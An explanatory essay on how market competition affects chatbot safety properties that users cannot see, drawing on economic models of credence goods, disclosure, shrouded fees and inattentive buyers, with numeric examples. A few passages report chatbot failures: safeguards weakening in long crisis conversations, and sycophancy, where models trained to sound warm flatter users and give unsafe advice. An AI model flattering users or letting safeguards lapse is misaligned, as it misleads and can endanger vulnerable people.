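# When market competition erodes safety properties that users of consumer AI products cannot see

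## Which safety properties of a chatbot can users not see?

Consumer AI products are artificial intelligence services that companies offer to the public, free or for a fee. Most are chatbots, programs that answer typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The most popular is ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* cites OpenAI's own count of more than a billion weekly users in September 2026. Google, Anthropic and Meta offer competing chatbots. People use these products for help with recipes and spreadsheets, but also with medical symptoms, loneliness and thoughts of suicide, and a bad answer can hurt them or someone else. A safety property is any feature of the product that changes how likely or how severe such harm is.

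Competition tends to improve the things buyers can judge, but economists have argued for some fifty years about its effect on the things they cannot, mostly in older trades such as car repair and medicine. Chatbots are a new case because some of their most important safety properties are unobservable, meaning that an ordinary user cannot check them before choosing a product, and often not after using it either.

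### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Clothes are a search good because a shopper can inspect them before paying. Wine is an experience good because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give both examples in *The Economics of Credence Goods* and trace the classification to the economist Phillip Nelson in 1970. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the credence good, whose quality remains uncertain to the buyer even after use.

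Car repair is the usual example. A driver whose car runs again knows that the fault is gone, but not whether the engine needed a new part or only an adjustment, or whether the mechanic really fitted the part on the bill. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, begin with the folk remedy of asking for the old part back. They also mention a US Department of Transportation survey that put unnecessary repairs at more than half of the total.

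Such markets need not fail. In their model, prices alone keep experts honest if customers are alike, it makes sense for them to stay with the expert who made the diagnosis, and they have one of two protections. Either they can verify what work the expert did, or a liability rule protects them from a cheap repair that does not solve the problem. The result does not hold if they have neither protection.

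### Sorting a chatbot's properties

A chatbot has properties of all three kinds, so it is more useful to classify its properties than the product as a whole. Users learn the price before signing up, and the speed and tone within minutes. They also notice refusals that get in their way, but it is much harder for them to notice when the chatbot answers a request it should have refused.

How a chatbot behaves in long crisis conversations is much harder for users to see. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that violates the safeguards. A careful buyer who tested the product with a single worrying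 message would see the hotline and be reassured. Most users never have a long conversation like this, and a person in the middle of one is badly placed to judge the chatbot's answers.

Safety improvements are as hard for users to see as failures. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that new training had raised safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI also introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, and safe responses across several such conversations rose by 39% on the then-default model. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with the summaries and answers without them. OpenAI offered this as evidence that the summaries did not make ordinary use worse, but it also means that ordinary use gave people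 no reason to favor the safer version.

Outsiders can observe some of this, with effort. The Youth AI Safety Institute, a testing body at the American organization Common Sense Media, put more than 4,000 prompts to ChatGPT before and after August 18, 2026, when OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* had promised "stronger built-in safety protections". After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating produced no alert to the parent; Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes testers keeping up such talk for as long as an hour. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations behind them. No family could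 run such a trial before choosing a chatbot. (The Institute takes some of its money from industry, including companies whose products it rates, and says that it has sole control of its findings.)

A more everyday example is reliability in a field the user doesn't know. People usually ask a chatbot about tenancy law because they don't know it, so they cannot judge whether the answer is right. Good answers on familiar subjects may lead them to trust the chatbot more than they should on others. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this gap in a simulated market. Each AI system had an accuracy score and a separate score for how well it would generalize, and some participants saw only the accuracy score.

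Users cannot tell from the finished product how long it was tested before release. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, developers know how their models performed on internal tests but do not disclose much of that information. They could publish those results. It is less clear that a company has the facts about the weakness in long conversations, since OpenAI wrote that it had learned of it over time.

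Users can see one of the two errors an age check can make. OpenAI conceded in *Building towards age prediction* that even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to tell who is under 18. Adults whom the check mistook for teenagers noticed the restrictions and complained, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported. A 13-year-old with an adult's account has no reason to complain, and the parents may not know the account exists. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that its adult-registered test accounts never switched to the teen mode over many days, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A company that tuned its age check to complaints alone would loosen it. But OpenAI's stated policy is to default to the under-18 version when in doubt, though users can't check how often the system applies that policy correctly.

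### Three ways a property escapes the market

Competition can also fail to protect safety when users see a flaw but mistake it for quality. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the evidence warrants, is visible in its replies, but users may take the agreement for insight. In one experiment (described in Bengio et al.), researchers trained some language models, the systems underneath chatbots, to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests.

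A company gains no users by improving a safety property that nobody sees, and it may lose users by improving one that they misread, if they mistake a franker chatbot for a worse one. Informing users can help in both cases, but in the second it means changing an impression that they have already formed and probably enjoy.

Some harms fall on people outside the transaction between the company and the user, which economists call externalities. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI systems that people use to make intimate images of someone without consent. The user sees exactly what the product does, and may have chosen it for that reason. The victim is not a customer, so they cannot respond by cancelling a subscription. Better information for users would not solve this problem, because they already know what the product does and the harm falls on someone else. Solving it requires making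 the company or the user pay, for example through liability for damages, or forbidding the conduct outright.

Real cases often combine these problems. When a chatbot handles a suicidal user badly, the user could not have seen the failure in advance and may have mistaken the chatbot's agreement for understanding, and the user's family suffers too. Disclosure could address only the harm that users would weigh when choosing a product.

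### What the companies compete for

ChatGPT has free and paid versions. Subscriptions bring in revenue directly, but free users are valuable too. The more time people spend with a product, the more chances its owner has to sell them a subscription or show them advertising. Their conversations also provide data that can help improve later models, and a large market share makes a company attractive to investors and business customers.

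Chatbots compete for users' time with more than other chatbots. The Decoder reported on a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 that listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competition. That August, OpenAI wrote, "Our goal isn't to hold people's attention", and added that it cared more about being helpful than about time spent or clicks. These positions are compatible, because a company can refuse to make time its target and still earn more when people stay longer. OpenAI does not say in either document which consideration takes priority when they conflict.

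Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for further tests risks losing users to less cautious developers. Users notice that a rival's model is newer and more capable, but not that the rival skipped weeks of tests.

When a chatbot is free, the company can't usefully lower its visible price any further, so it has to compete for users on other things they notice, such as speed, warmth and willingness to answer. The company also can't charge more for a better product, which is the usual reward for quality. Better crisis safeguards can repay the company only by attracting more users or keeping them longer, and for that users would have to know about the safeguards.

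### The unraveling argument

According to a well-known argument that economists call unraveling, users would know about a chatbot's safety properties because companies would tell them. W. Kip Viscusi gave an early version in 1978, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed it in 1981. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the argument and the many ways it can fail.

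Suppose three companies sell chatbots that differ only in how well they handle a crisis. If users could tell them apart, they would pay $30 a month for the best, $20 for the middle one and $10 for the worst. They cannot, but they know these levels exist, so they will pay the average, $20, for any of them. Each company can publish a verified safety score at no cost.

The best company publishes because it can then charge $30 instead of $20. Users now know that a silent company is either the middle one or the worst, which are worth $15 on average, so the middle company publishes too and charges $20. Only the worst company stays silent, and users who realize this will pay it $10. Users therefore learn the quality of all three companies without any law requiring them to publish.

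Disclosure also changes which improvements are profitable. Suppose raising the worst chatbot to the middle level costs $4 per user a month. While all three companies disclose nothing, the worst one can charge $20 whether or not it spends the $4. Once scores are public, spending the $4 lets it charge $20 instead of $10.

Small changes stop the process. If publishing costs $6 per user, the best company still publishes, because it keeps $24 instead of the $20 it would get by staying silent. The middle company would keep only $14 by publishing, less than the $15 it gets by staying silent, so it doesn't publish, and users can't tell it from the worst company. The process also stops if publishing is free but users draw no conclusion from silence and keep paying $20 to any company without a score. The worst company then collects $10 a month more than its product is worth to them. Models of hidden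 flaws start by assuming that buyers behave this way.

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the full result:

- Quality has a single, clear dimension, so that everyone ranks the products in the same order.
- Each seller knows its own quality completely, and buyers do not.
- Disclosure costs nothing.
- The seller is a monopolist, or the market is competitive and sellers do not respond strategically to one another.
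- Buyers will pay something for every improvement in quality.
- Buyers are all alike.
- Buyers draw the correct conclusion when a seller stays silent.
- Everyone knows what range of quality is on the market.

Several of these assumptions look weak for chatbots. Safety has many dimensions, and a safeguard that one adult values is a nuisance to another. Companies do not fully know the quality of their own products, and where buyers realize this, a company with bad test results can pass for one that has no results. People who never expect to be in a crisis may pay nothing extra for a chatbot that would respond better in one. Users also lack a common scale for comparing products. A 50% improvement on OpenAI's own test conversations, for example, does not show how ChatGPT compares with its rivals. The assumption that disclosure is free may be the least problematic, since large developers run many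 of the relevant tests anyway, although independent verification would cost money. Dranove and Jin report that voluntary disclosure is incomplete in many markets.

The argument depends little on competition between sellers. Skeptical buyers create the pressure to disclose, so a monopolist faces it too, and adding a second seller can weaken it. In one model that Dranove and Jin discuss, two firms may withhold information about quality even when disclosure is free, because disclosure could intensify price competition between them.

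Other models also give mixed results. Research on product liability, as summarized in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), finds that the less consumers can see of a product's safety, the further sellers' care tends to fall below the level best for society. The same research includes cases in which sellers of close substitutes spend too much on safety to win customers from each other. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models firms that build services on another company's AI model and lose money when that model causes accidents. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit, while the company that supplies the model may invest too little. Since theory allows either result, the question is under what conditions adding rivals lowers hidden safety.

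## When does hiding a flaw survive competition?

If every company in a market hides the same flaw, a rival could fix it, tell the public and win everyone's customers. The economist Shapiro made this argument in 1995 about manufacturers that sell equipment cheaply and then overcharge for what buyers need afterwards. Shapiro thought a manufacturer with a lower overall price would profit from advertising it. Other economists have since worked out when the rival would rather keep quiet. Their main models concern hidden prices, and not all of their results apply to hidden safety flaws.

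### Why a rival hotel keeps quiet

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) defines a shrouded attribute as a feature that a firm hides even though it could reveal it at almost no cost. One example in the paper is printer ink. Over a printer's life, the patented cartridges cost ten times as much as the machine, but in research the paper cites, only 3% of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer.

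The model has a base good, such as a hotel room, and an add-on, such as parking or phone calls. Naive consumers choose a hotel by the room price alone. Sophisticated consumers assume the worst of a hidden price, as in the unraveling argument, and expect the add-ons to be expensive. Events run in this order:

1. Each hotel sets a room price and an add-on price, and decides whether to advertise the add-on price, which it can do for free.
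2. Guests choose a hotel. Those who expect expensive add-ons can arrange a substitute in advance, at some trouble to themselves.
3. Guests who arranged nothing discover the add-on price at the hotel and pay it.

Suppose a room costs Hilton $100 to provide, the add-ons cost it nothing, and each guest spends $20 on them. All guests are naive. Competition pushes the room price down to $80, because each guest still brings in $100 in total. A rival chain, which Gabaix and Laibson call Transparent, charges $100 with everything included and runs ads warning about add-on prices elsewhere.

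Guests understand the warning, so they can avoid Hilton's add-on fees by bringing a cell phone and taking a taxi instead of renting a car that needs parking. This costs them perhaps $10 in inconvenience. A stay at Hilton then costs $90 in all, against $100 at Transparent, so they book with Hilton. The guests are better off, but Transparent has gained no customers and Hilton has lost its add-on revenue. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Customers who learn about the add-on fees become less profitable, so no firm wants to teach them.

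Even if guests could not use a cell phone or a taxi to avoid the add-on charges, Transparent would have little reason to tell them about those charges. Sarver (2024) points out in *Shrouded Attributes*, a set of lecture notes on the model, that both hotels would cost an informed guest $100 in total and Transparent could at best break even.

Sarver also works through an example with both naive and sophisticated guests. If three quarters of guests are naive, the competitive room price is $85. Naive guests pay $105 with add-ons, while sophisticated guests pay $85 and accept $10 of inconvenience to avoid them. To attract anyone with open prices, Transparent would have to charge less than $95 in total for a room that costs it $100. If only a quarter of guests are naive, there is less add-on revenue to subsidize the room, and its price rises to $95. Staying at Hilton then costs a sophisticated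 guest $105, including the inconvenience. Transparent can reveal the add-on prices, charge $95 for the room and $9 for the add-ons, and make $4 on each guest, so hiding does not survive. When the add-ons cost nothing to supply, hiding survives if the naive share of guests is larger than the cost of avoiding the add-ons divided by their price, which here is $10 divided by $20, or one half.

In this fully competitive version, the hotels gain nothing from hiding. The add-on revenue goes back to guests through lower room prices, and the main effect is that naive guests pay for part of the sophisticated guests' stay. The inconvenience is still a real loss, because guests go to $10 of trouble to avoid something that costs the hotel nothing to provide.

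### When the visible price cannot fall

Hiding a charge can bring companies a lasting profit if something stops them from returning the money to customers through lower visible prices. In *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017) start from the model of Gabaix and Laibson and add a price floor, a level below which the visible price cannot usefully fall. They also assume that no buyer can avoid the hidden charge. A rival that reveals the charge now has a different problem from Transparent's, because customers who learn that the product costs more than they thought may stop buying it from anyone.

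Suppose an online service costs $4 per user to run and has a visible price of zero. Each company can also collect up to $16 per user in charges that naive users ignore, though an informed user would pay at most $10 in total. While every company hides the charge, none of them wins users by lowering it, so they all collect the full $16. They would like to undercut each other on the visible price, but it can't go below zero. They therefore make $12 in profit per user and divide the users among them.

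Now suppose one company reveals what everyone charges. It can't win the market by asking for slightly less than $16, because informed users won't pay more than $10. It has to come down to $10, and at that price it serves every user at a profit of $6. It will stay silent if its share of the $12 is at least $6. In general, hiding can survive if the following holds for every company:

s(f + a − c) ≥ v − c

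Here s is the company's share of users, f is the price floor, a is the largest possible hidden charge, c is the cost of serving a user, and v is the most an informed user would pay, given the alternatives. The left side is the company's profit if it stays silent, and the right side is its profit if it speaks up. The table gives both profits for companies of equal size, in dollars per user in the whole market.

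| Number of companies | Profit from silence | Profit from revealing, if the service is worth $10 | Profit from revealing, if it is worth $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.00 | 6.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 6.00 | −1.00 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 6.00 | −1.00 |

With two equal companies and a service worth $10, each company earns $6 whether it stays silent or reveals the flaw, so hiding can survive, though other outcomes are possible. If the companies split the market 60 to 40, the smaller one earns only $4.80 from silence and prefers to reveal the flaw. With three equal companies, silence earns each only $4, and with ten only $1.20, so the hiding ends. Users then compare full prices, and competition drives the total price down from $16 to the $4 cost. Users who had been losing $6 on the service now gain $6.

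If the service is worth only $3 to an informed user, companies will hide the flaw no matter how many of them compete. A company that told the truth could charge at most $3 for a service that costs $4 to provide, so it would do better to close. By staying silent, each company earns something even when there are a hundred of them, and each user loses $13.

Sophisticated users can help only if the product is worth its cost. With two companies and the $10 service, one sophisticated user in ten is enough, because each company then earns $5.40 by staying silent and $6 by revealing. Sophisticated users avoid the $3 service, and the companies keep selling it to naive users. Heidhues and colleagues conclude that if many firms have entered an industry and still hide their charges, the product is probably not worth what it costs to make.

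The calculation assumes that rivals keep their prices unchanged while the company that discloses the flaw takes their users. In practice, rivals could soon cut their prices, and the $6 would disappear. A company that expects this has less reason to disclose, so flaws may stay hidden longer than the table suggests.

### Why the price floor matters

Without a floor, the companies in the example would pay people to join. A user who brings in $16 and costs $4 to serve is worth $12, and competition would push the joining payment up to that amount. Companies could keep hiding the charge, since none could profit by exposing it, but users of the $10 service would pay only $4 overall, the same as under open pricing. Users of the $3 service would lose $1 each instead of $13.

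For many products the price floor is close to zero, because a company that paid $12 for every new account would attract crowds who took the money and never used the service. The law can also create a floor. US rules stop mutual funds from treating new investors better than existing ones, which rules out a cash bonus for joining. Suspicion may be another source, since buyers who see a very low price may conclude that "there must be a catch".

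Free chatbots fit this description on price. But whatever companies spend to attract free users in other ways, such as by offering a faster model, reduces the profit from hiding a flaw. A price of zero is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that profits are protected from competition. Overall losses would not be evidence against protected profits, because Heidhues and colleagues count only the profit from serving users, before subtracting the costs of entering the market and finding customers.

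A worse product can survive competition because a better one exists. Suppose the companies also sell an openly priced service that is worth $12 and costs $4 to provide. Competition keeps its price at $4, so an informed user gains $8 from it. Naive users still choose the free service because they think they are getting $10 for nothing. If a company exposed the hidden charge, those users would all move to the better service, on which no company makes a profit. Hiding therefore survives whether there are three companies or ten, although three would be enough to end it if the better service didn't exist.

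Heidhues and colleagues see this pattern in American mutual funds. Many researchers think that cheap index funds, which follow the market, serve investors better than most actively managed funds, though others dispute this. Yet the number of active funds grew from 426 in 1975, just before low-cost index funds appeared, to 7,223 in 2012. The seller of a better product has a reason to educate the public only if it earns enough on that product. Vanguard, which specializes in index funds, has tried to educate investors for decades, but its margins are thin. In 1999 it managed $442 billion with an advertising budget of $8 million.

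### From hidden prices to hidden safety

A hidden fee moves money from the user to the company. Leaving out a safeguard saves the company money or keeps people using the product longer, but the user may lose far more than the company gains. The user's mistake is also different, because they overestimate what the product is worth to them but may understand its price.

In *The Market for Deceptive Products*, an earlier version of their 2017 paper, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2012) briefly consider this kind of mistake. They write that no firm ever has a reason to correct it if the market has only one kind of product, and that mistakes about value and mistakes about price have equivalent effects if a better product is also available. In the 2017 version, they add that such a mistake can create a market for a product that informed buyers would not want.

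These results apply to flaws that no company knows how to fix. If every chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations, as ChatGPT's can, a company that warns the public makes all chatbots less attractive, including its own. OpenAI published the weakness anyway, so companies must sometimes have reasons to disclose flaws that these models leave out. For example, the models don't include courts, journalists or regulators.

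When a company can fix a safety flaw, a price floor matters much less than it does for hidden prices, because a lower price would not make up for the harm. Suppose leaving out a safeguard saves a company $3 per user and does the average user $50 worth of harm. Even with no price floor, competition could lower the price by only $3, leaving the user $47 worse off. If the company had instead charged a hidden fee of $3, the same price cut would have left the user no worse off.

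But the same $47 creates an opportunity for a rival, which could restore the safeguard, raise its price by $10, and still offer informed users a much better deal. Gabaix and Laibson have a similar result in the general version of their model, where hiding survives only if the subsidy from naive to sophisticated buyers is at least as large as the waste that overpricing causes. By this reasoning, the most harmful safety cuts should disappear first.

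The weak point is the assumption that buyers can be informed. Heidhues and colleagues assume that one company can teach all buyers about all hidden charges for free. They call this unrealistically extreme for most markets, and use it to show that firms may keep quiet even when informing buyers is easy. If informing buyers costs anything at all, hiding the charges becomes the only stable outcome wherever it was already profitable. Safety is also harder to inform people about than prices. A hotel guest who hears about parking fees can ask what the parking costs, but a chatbot user who hears that a rival handles suicidal users better can't easily check, and a careless company can make the same claim.

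Whether a company gains from adding a better safeguard depends on how many users respond. Suppose three companies of equal size offer free chatbots and each earns $12 per customer from advertising and upgrades. With a third of the market, each earns $4 when averaged over all users in the market. A better crisis safeguard would reduce earnings per customer to $9, because some conversations would end sooner. If one company adds the safeguard, announces it and wins every user, its market-wide average rises to $9. If only a tenth of its rivals' users believe the announcement, care and switch, its share rises from a third to 40%, but its average falls to $3.60. It would need to win a sixth of its rivals' users to break even.

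With ten companies, the break-even point is only about 4% of rivals' users, because a small company has less to lose and more people to win over. More rivals therefore help with hidden safety too, as long as some users respond to the announcement. If none do, every company is better off leaving the safeguard out, whether there are three companies or ten. When a crowded market keeps a product's flaws hidden, Heidhues and colleagues would suspect that the product isn't worth its cost. With chatbots, another possible explanation is that the product is valuable but users can't tell whose safety claims are true.

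The curse of debiasing carries over best when a company earns money from the risky use itself. Someone who learns that a chatbot is unreliable in a crisis might keep using it for spreadsheets and call a friend at night instead. Like the hotel guest with a cell phone, this user keeps the cheap base product and avoids the use that brings in extra revenue, so a rival gains little by teaching them to do this. The argument doesn't fit a company that saves money by shortening its tests before release, because it keeps that saving however carefully people use the product.

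Users are also less likely to learn from experience about a missing safeguard than about a hidden charge. Gabaix and Laibson expect firms to gradually stop hiding any particular charge as customers learn about it, although new customers and new charges can keep the practice going. They cite evidence that people pay fewer add-on fees at a bank the longer they have been customers. Every hotel guest who parks sees the charge on the bill, but few chatbot users ever need a crisis safeguard, and those who do may not connect the harm with its absence.

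Real users are probably somewhere between naive and sophisticated. In *Competitive Markets with Imperfectly Discerning Consumers* (2024), buyers sense that a low price implies hidden costs but don't know exactly how the two are related. Many people suspect that a free chatbot has hidden costs, but if all the leading chatbots have a free version, the price doesn't help users tell which is safer.

Some later models that deal directly with quality are less encouraging about competition. Gamp and Krähmer (2022), in *Competition in search markets with naive consumers*, let firms design inferior products for buyers who misjudge them. As searching among sellers gets easier, the share of superior products falls toward zero. Sophisticated buyers also suffer, because they have to search longer to find a good product. Johnen and Somogyi (2024), in *Deceptive Features on Platforms*, find that online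 platforms hide more fees when the sellers on them compete harder.

### Why companies invent new hidden charges

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2016), in *Exploitative Innovation*, compare a company's incentive to invent a new hidden charge with its incentive to improve the product. If the visible price can fall freely, the two incentives are equally strong, and each depends on how much of the invention rivals cannot copy. A company then gains nothing from an invention that every rival can copy, because competition passes the gain on to buyers.

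A binding price floor changes this. In the earlier example of the $3 service with three equal companies, if one company finds a way to raise the hidden charge from $16 to $19, the others copy it immediately. None of them can lower the visible price, so the first company keeps an extra $3 on a third of the users, or $1 per user in the market. If it had instead made the service worth 50 cents more to users, and the others had copied that, it would have gained nothing.

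The inventor may even want its rivals to copy the charge. Three companies could not keep the charge hidden with the $10 service, because each earned $4 by staying silent and could earn $6 by disclosing it. Suppose one of them invents a way to collect $25 instead of $16. If all three use it, each earns $7 by staying silent, so none of them discloses the charge. The invention is worth the full $7 to its inventor, because without it the hiding would have ended and profits would have fallen to zero.

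Companies may not, on the other hand, welcome an improvement to their service. If the service is worth $7, three companies all hide the flaw, because each makes $4 by hiding it and would make only $3 by revealing it. If an improvement raised the value of every company's service to $9, a company would make $5 by revealing the flaw. The companies would then stop hiding it and each would lose its $4, so a company might pay to prevent the improvement.

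Heidhues and colleagues think this helps explain the credit card business, where issuers kept inventing teaser rates and confusing payment schedules that competitors could copy immediately. Hotels, whose visible prices have more room to fall, seem less interested in inventing cancellation and change fees. The researchers accept that the contrast has other plausible explanations.

They also remark that an invention that cuts costs works like one that raises hidden charges, because both increase the profit on each user. The cost-cutting invention could be a harmless gain in efficiency or a way to skip safety tests without users noticing. In both cases, the company has a reason to adopt it, even if it expects its rivals to do the same.

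A harmful cost cut can also make hiding the flaw more stable. Suppose three companies offer the $10 service and all drop a safeguard, which cuts their costs from $4 to $3 but lowers the true value of the service to $5. Each company now earns $4.33 by staying silent. A company that told users the truth but could not restore the safeguard would earn only $2, so all three stay silent. If it could restore the safeguard and users believed it, it would earn $6, and the hiding would end.

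## What do firms cut when buyers compare only what they can see?

Some shoppers read the ingredients on a snack, while others, whom economists call inattentive consumers, look only at the price. A manufacturer can win over the inattentive shoppers by using cheaper ingredients and charging less. The economist Yongmin Chen used this example in the University of Colorado's *‘Cheaters’ profit from ‘fine print’* (2009) to explain a model he built with Mark Armstrong. The firm in the hotel example hid a charge that a rival could expose, but here the ingredients are already on the packet and some buyers don't read them.

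Inattention of this kind is common. *Inattentive Consumers and Product Quality* (Armstrong and Chen, 2007) cites a British survey of bank customers in which 18% knew exactly what interest they would pay on an unauthorized overdraft and 43% did not know at all.

### Why about half the sellers cheat

In the model, each seller offers either a good product or a worthless one. Suppose the good one costs $10 to make and is worth $20 to any buyer, while the worthless one costs nothing to make. Everyone sees all the prices. Attentive buyers also see the quality, but inattentive buyers assume that every product is good and take the cheapest.

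With two or three sellers, no fixed set of prices and qualities can last. If they all sold the good product at its cost of $10, one of them could offer the worthless product for $9.99 and win every inattentive buyer. If they all gave the worthless product away, one of them could sell the good product to the attentive buyers for up to $20. Each seller therefore has to be unpredictable, which economists model as choosing at random (a mixed strategy).

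With two sellers and half of the buyers attentive, each seller picks a price between $5.86 and $20. The product is worthless if the price is below $14.14 and good if it is above. At exactly $14.14, the seller earns the same either way, because the good product would attract just enough attentive buyers to cover the extra $10 it costs. Each seller sells the worthless product 59% of the time.

The general condition for the chance of cheating, P, is

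(P / (1 − P))ⁿ⁻¹ = k × [1 + (1 − P)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − λ) / λ], with k = (1 − λ)c / (λ(v − c))

where n is the number of sellers, λ is the share of attentive buyers, c is the cost of the good product and v is its value. The left side compares two chances. An honest seller who charges the full $20 makes a sale only if all the rivals are cheating, since otherwise attentive buyers find a good product for less. A cheat who charges $14.14 makes a sale only if all the rivals are honest and therefore dearer. Both strategies have to pay equally well, so neither event can become vastly more likely than the other. Suppose there were eleven sellers and each cheated 60% of the time. It would then be about 58 times as likely that all ten rivals were cheating as that all ten were honest, and sellers would do much better to switch to the good product. With many sellers, the two chances stay in proportion only if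 P is close to one half.

The table gives the chance that any one seller cheats, for the same $10 cost and $20 value.

| Attentive buyers | 2 sellers | 3 sellers | 10 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 78% | 56% |
| 50% | 59% | 53% | 50% |
| 90% | 11% | 26% | 44% |

Adding sellers therefore reduces cheating when hardly any buyers pay attention and increases it when almost all do. Once there are a fair number of sellers, the effect reverses when the share of buyers who pay attention equals the cost of the good product divided by its value, which is one half here.

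More cheating does not necessarily leave buyers worse off on average, because prices also fall. When half of the buyers are attentive, adding a third seller turns an average loss of $1.72 per buyer into a gain of 67 cents. When 90% are attentive, adding a third seller lowers the average gain from $7.73 to $7.50, but with ten sellers it is $8.95. Attentive buyers get nearly all of that gain. As the number of sellers grows, their gain approaches the full $10, while inattentive buyers gain almost nothing because they get a worthless product for a price close to zero.

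The results on adding sellers come from the 2007 working paper. The abstract of the published article, *Inattentive consumers and product quality* (2009), still reports that about half of sellers cheat when there are many of them, but omits the effects of extra sellers on profits and buyers. It gives more emphasis to the harm inattentive buyers do to attentive ones. Attentive buyers pay more because an honest seller whose rivals may be cheating faces less competition for their business, whereas in the hotel example sophisticated guests got a cheap room at the expense of naive ones.

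Inattentive buyers would fare worse in a market for unsafe products than they do in the model, because an unsafe chatbot can harm them in a way that a free but worthless snack can't. Price also reveals quality perfectly in the model, so Armstrong and Chen expect even inattentive buyers to learn from experience if they buy often. They think the model best fits rare purchases, such as life insurance. A crisis safeguard is more like those purchases than everyday chat is.

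Some of the inattention may also be reasonable. Sellers would behave the same way if the "inattentive" buyers knew the quality but lost nothing when it was low. Someone who only asks a chatbot about spreadsheets may be such a buyer. This user would not be making a mistake by ignoring the chatbot's crisis safeguards, but the company would have the same reason to neglect them.

### Why more attention can cost buyers money

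If more buyers pay attention, sellers cheat less and the market as a whole produces more value, but buyers may at first be worse off. In the two-seller example, raising the attentive share from 10% to 25% increases the average buyer's loss from $1.70 to $3.06. At 50% the loss falls back to $1.72, and at 75% the average buyer gains $3.74.

Sellers' profits explain the dip. When nearly everyone is inattentive, both sellers offer a worthless product and undercut each other until its price is very low. When more buyers are attentive, it becomes worthwhile to sell the good product at a high price, so the two sellers compete directly less often. Their combined profit rises from $1.87 per buyer when 10% are attentive to $5.86 when half are, and then falls again. As Chen told the University of Colorado, firms "may compete less aggressively on prices" when more consumers notice quality. Attentive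 buyers gain throughout, but inattentive buyers are worse off because they face higher prices and still often get the worthless product.

This warning applies more to small information campaigns than to information itself. It also depends on prices being able to rise. If a product stays free, its users can't lose in this way, though the company could still make them worse off through more advertising or tighter limits on use.

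### When better price information lowers quality

The cheating in Armstrong and Chen's model depends on buyers who ignore quality altogether. *Monopolistic Competition when Price and Quality are not Perfectly Observable* (Dranove and Satterthwaite, 1992) shows that quality can suffer even when every buyer searches sensibly. Buyers in its model incur a search cost as they go from seller to seller, and they see both price and quality only roughly. Each manufacturer chooses its price and quality with this in mind.

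Suppose a manufacturer can either cut its price by a dollar or spend a dollar more on quality, and either would bring in 100 customers. Then a comparison service makes prices easy to see. A dollar off the price now brings in 300 customers, while a dollar of quality still brings in 100, so the manufacturer spends less on quality and cuts the price. Buyers may welcome the lower price up to a point, but Dranove and Satterthwaite find that price competition can become so intense, relative to quality competition, that firms choose severely inadequate quality and welfare falls. They also find that better information about quality can raise or lower welfare, so a rule that informs buyers about one attribute needs checking for its effect on the others.

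Hidden charges can also lead buyers to put more weight on price. *Excessive Competition for Headline Prices* (Inderst and Obradovits, 2016) models two sellers. Some buyers compare both offers, and the rest see only one. No buyer notices the hidden charges, so both sellers set them as high as they can. The buyers who compare choose the offer with the most quality per dollar of visible price, a habit known as relative thinking.

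Suppose a good product is worth $100 and costs $70 to provide, while an inferior one is worth $50 and costs $40. If both sell at cost with no hidden charges, the good product offers $1.43 of value per dollar and the inferior one $1.25, so buyers who compare them choose the good one. Now suppose each seller collects $30 per sale in hidden charges, and competition lowers the visible prices by the same amount, to $40 and $10. The good product now offers $2.50 of value per visible dollar and the inferior one $5, so the same buyers choose the inferior one. The full prices are still $70 and $40, so these buyers would have been $20 better off with the good product.

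Sellers who foresee this may stop offering the good product. If half of the buyers compare offers, both sellers keep offering it as long as the hidden charge is no more than $30. If 80% compare, the limit drops to $15. So when more buyers compare offers, a smaller hidden charge is enough to bring inferior products into the market.

The effect can reverse if a seller can reveal everyone's hidden charges at no cost. The curse of debiasing would discourage this among hotels, but here the seller of the good product may gain from it, because visible prices rise again and the difference in quality counts for more. If 60% of buyers compare offers, the threat of exposure keeps both sellers offering good quality for hidden charges of up to $30, instead of $23. If 80% do, the threat works for any charge the model allows. Inderst and Obradovits conclude that competition works well once consumer protection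 has limited what firms can hide, but poorly as a substitute for it. *Excessive Competition on Headline Prices* (2023), the published version, also warns in its abstract that competition can make the harm worse.

They extend the argument to costs that a firm quietly shifts to its customers, such as those of a malfunctioning product, which makes it relevant to safety. If a company skips a safeguard and uses the savings to lower its subscription price, quality looks less important to buyers who judge differences as ratios. This form of the argument doesn't apply to a free chatbot, because its visible price is already zero.

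### One budget, two attributes

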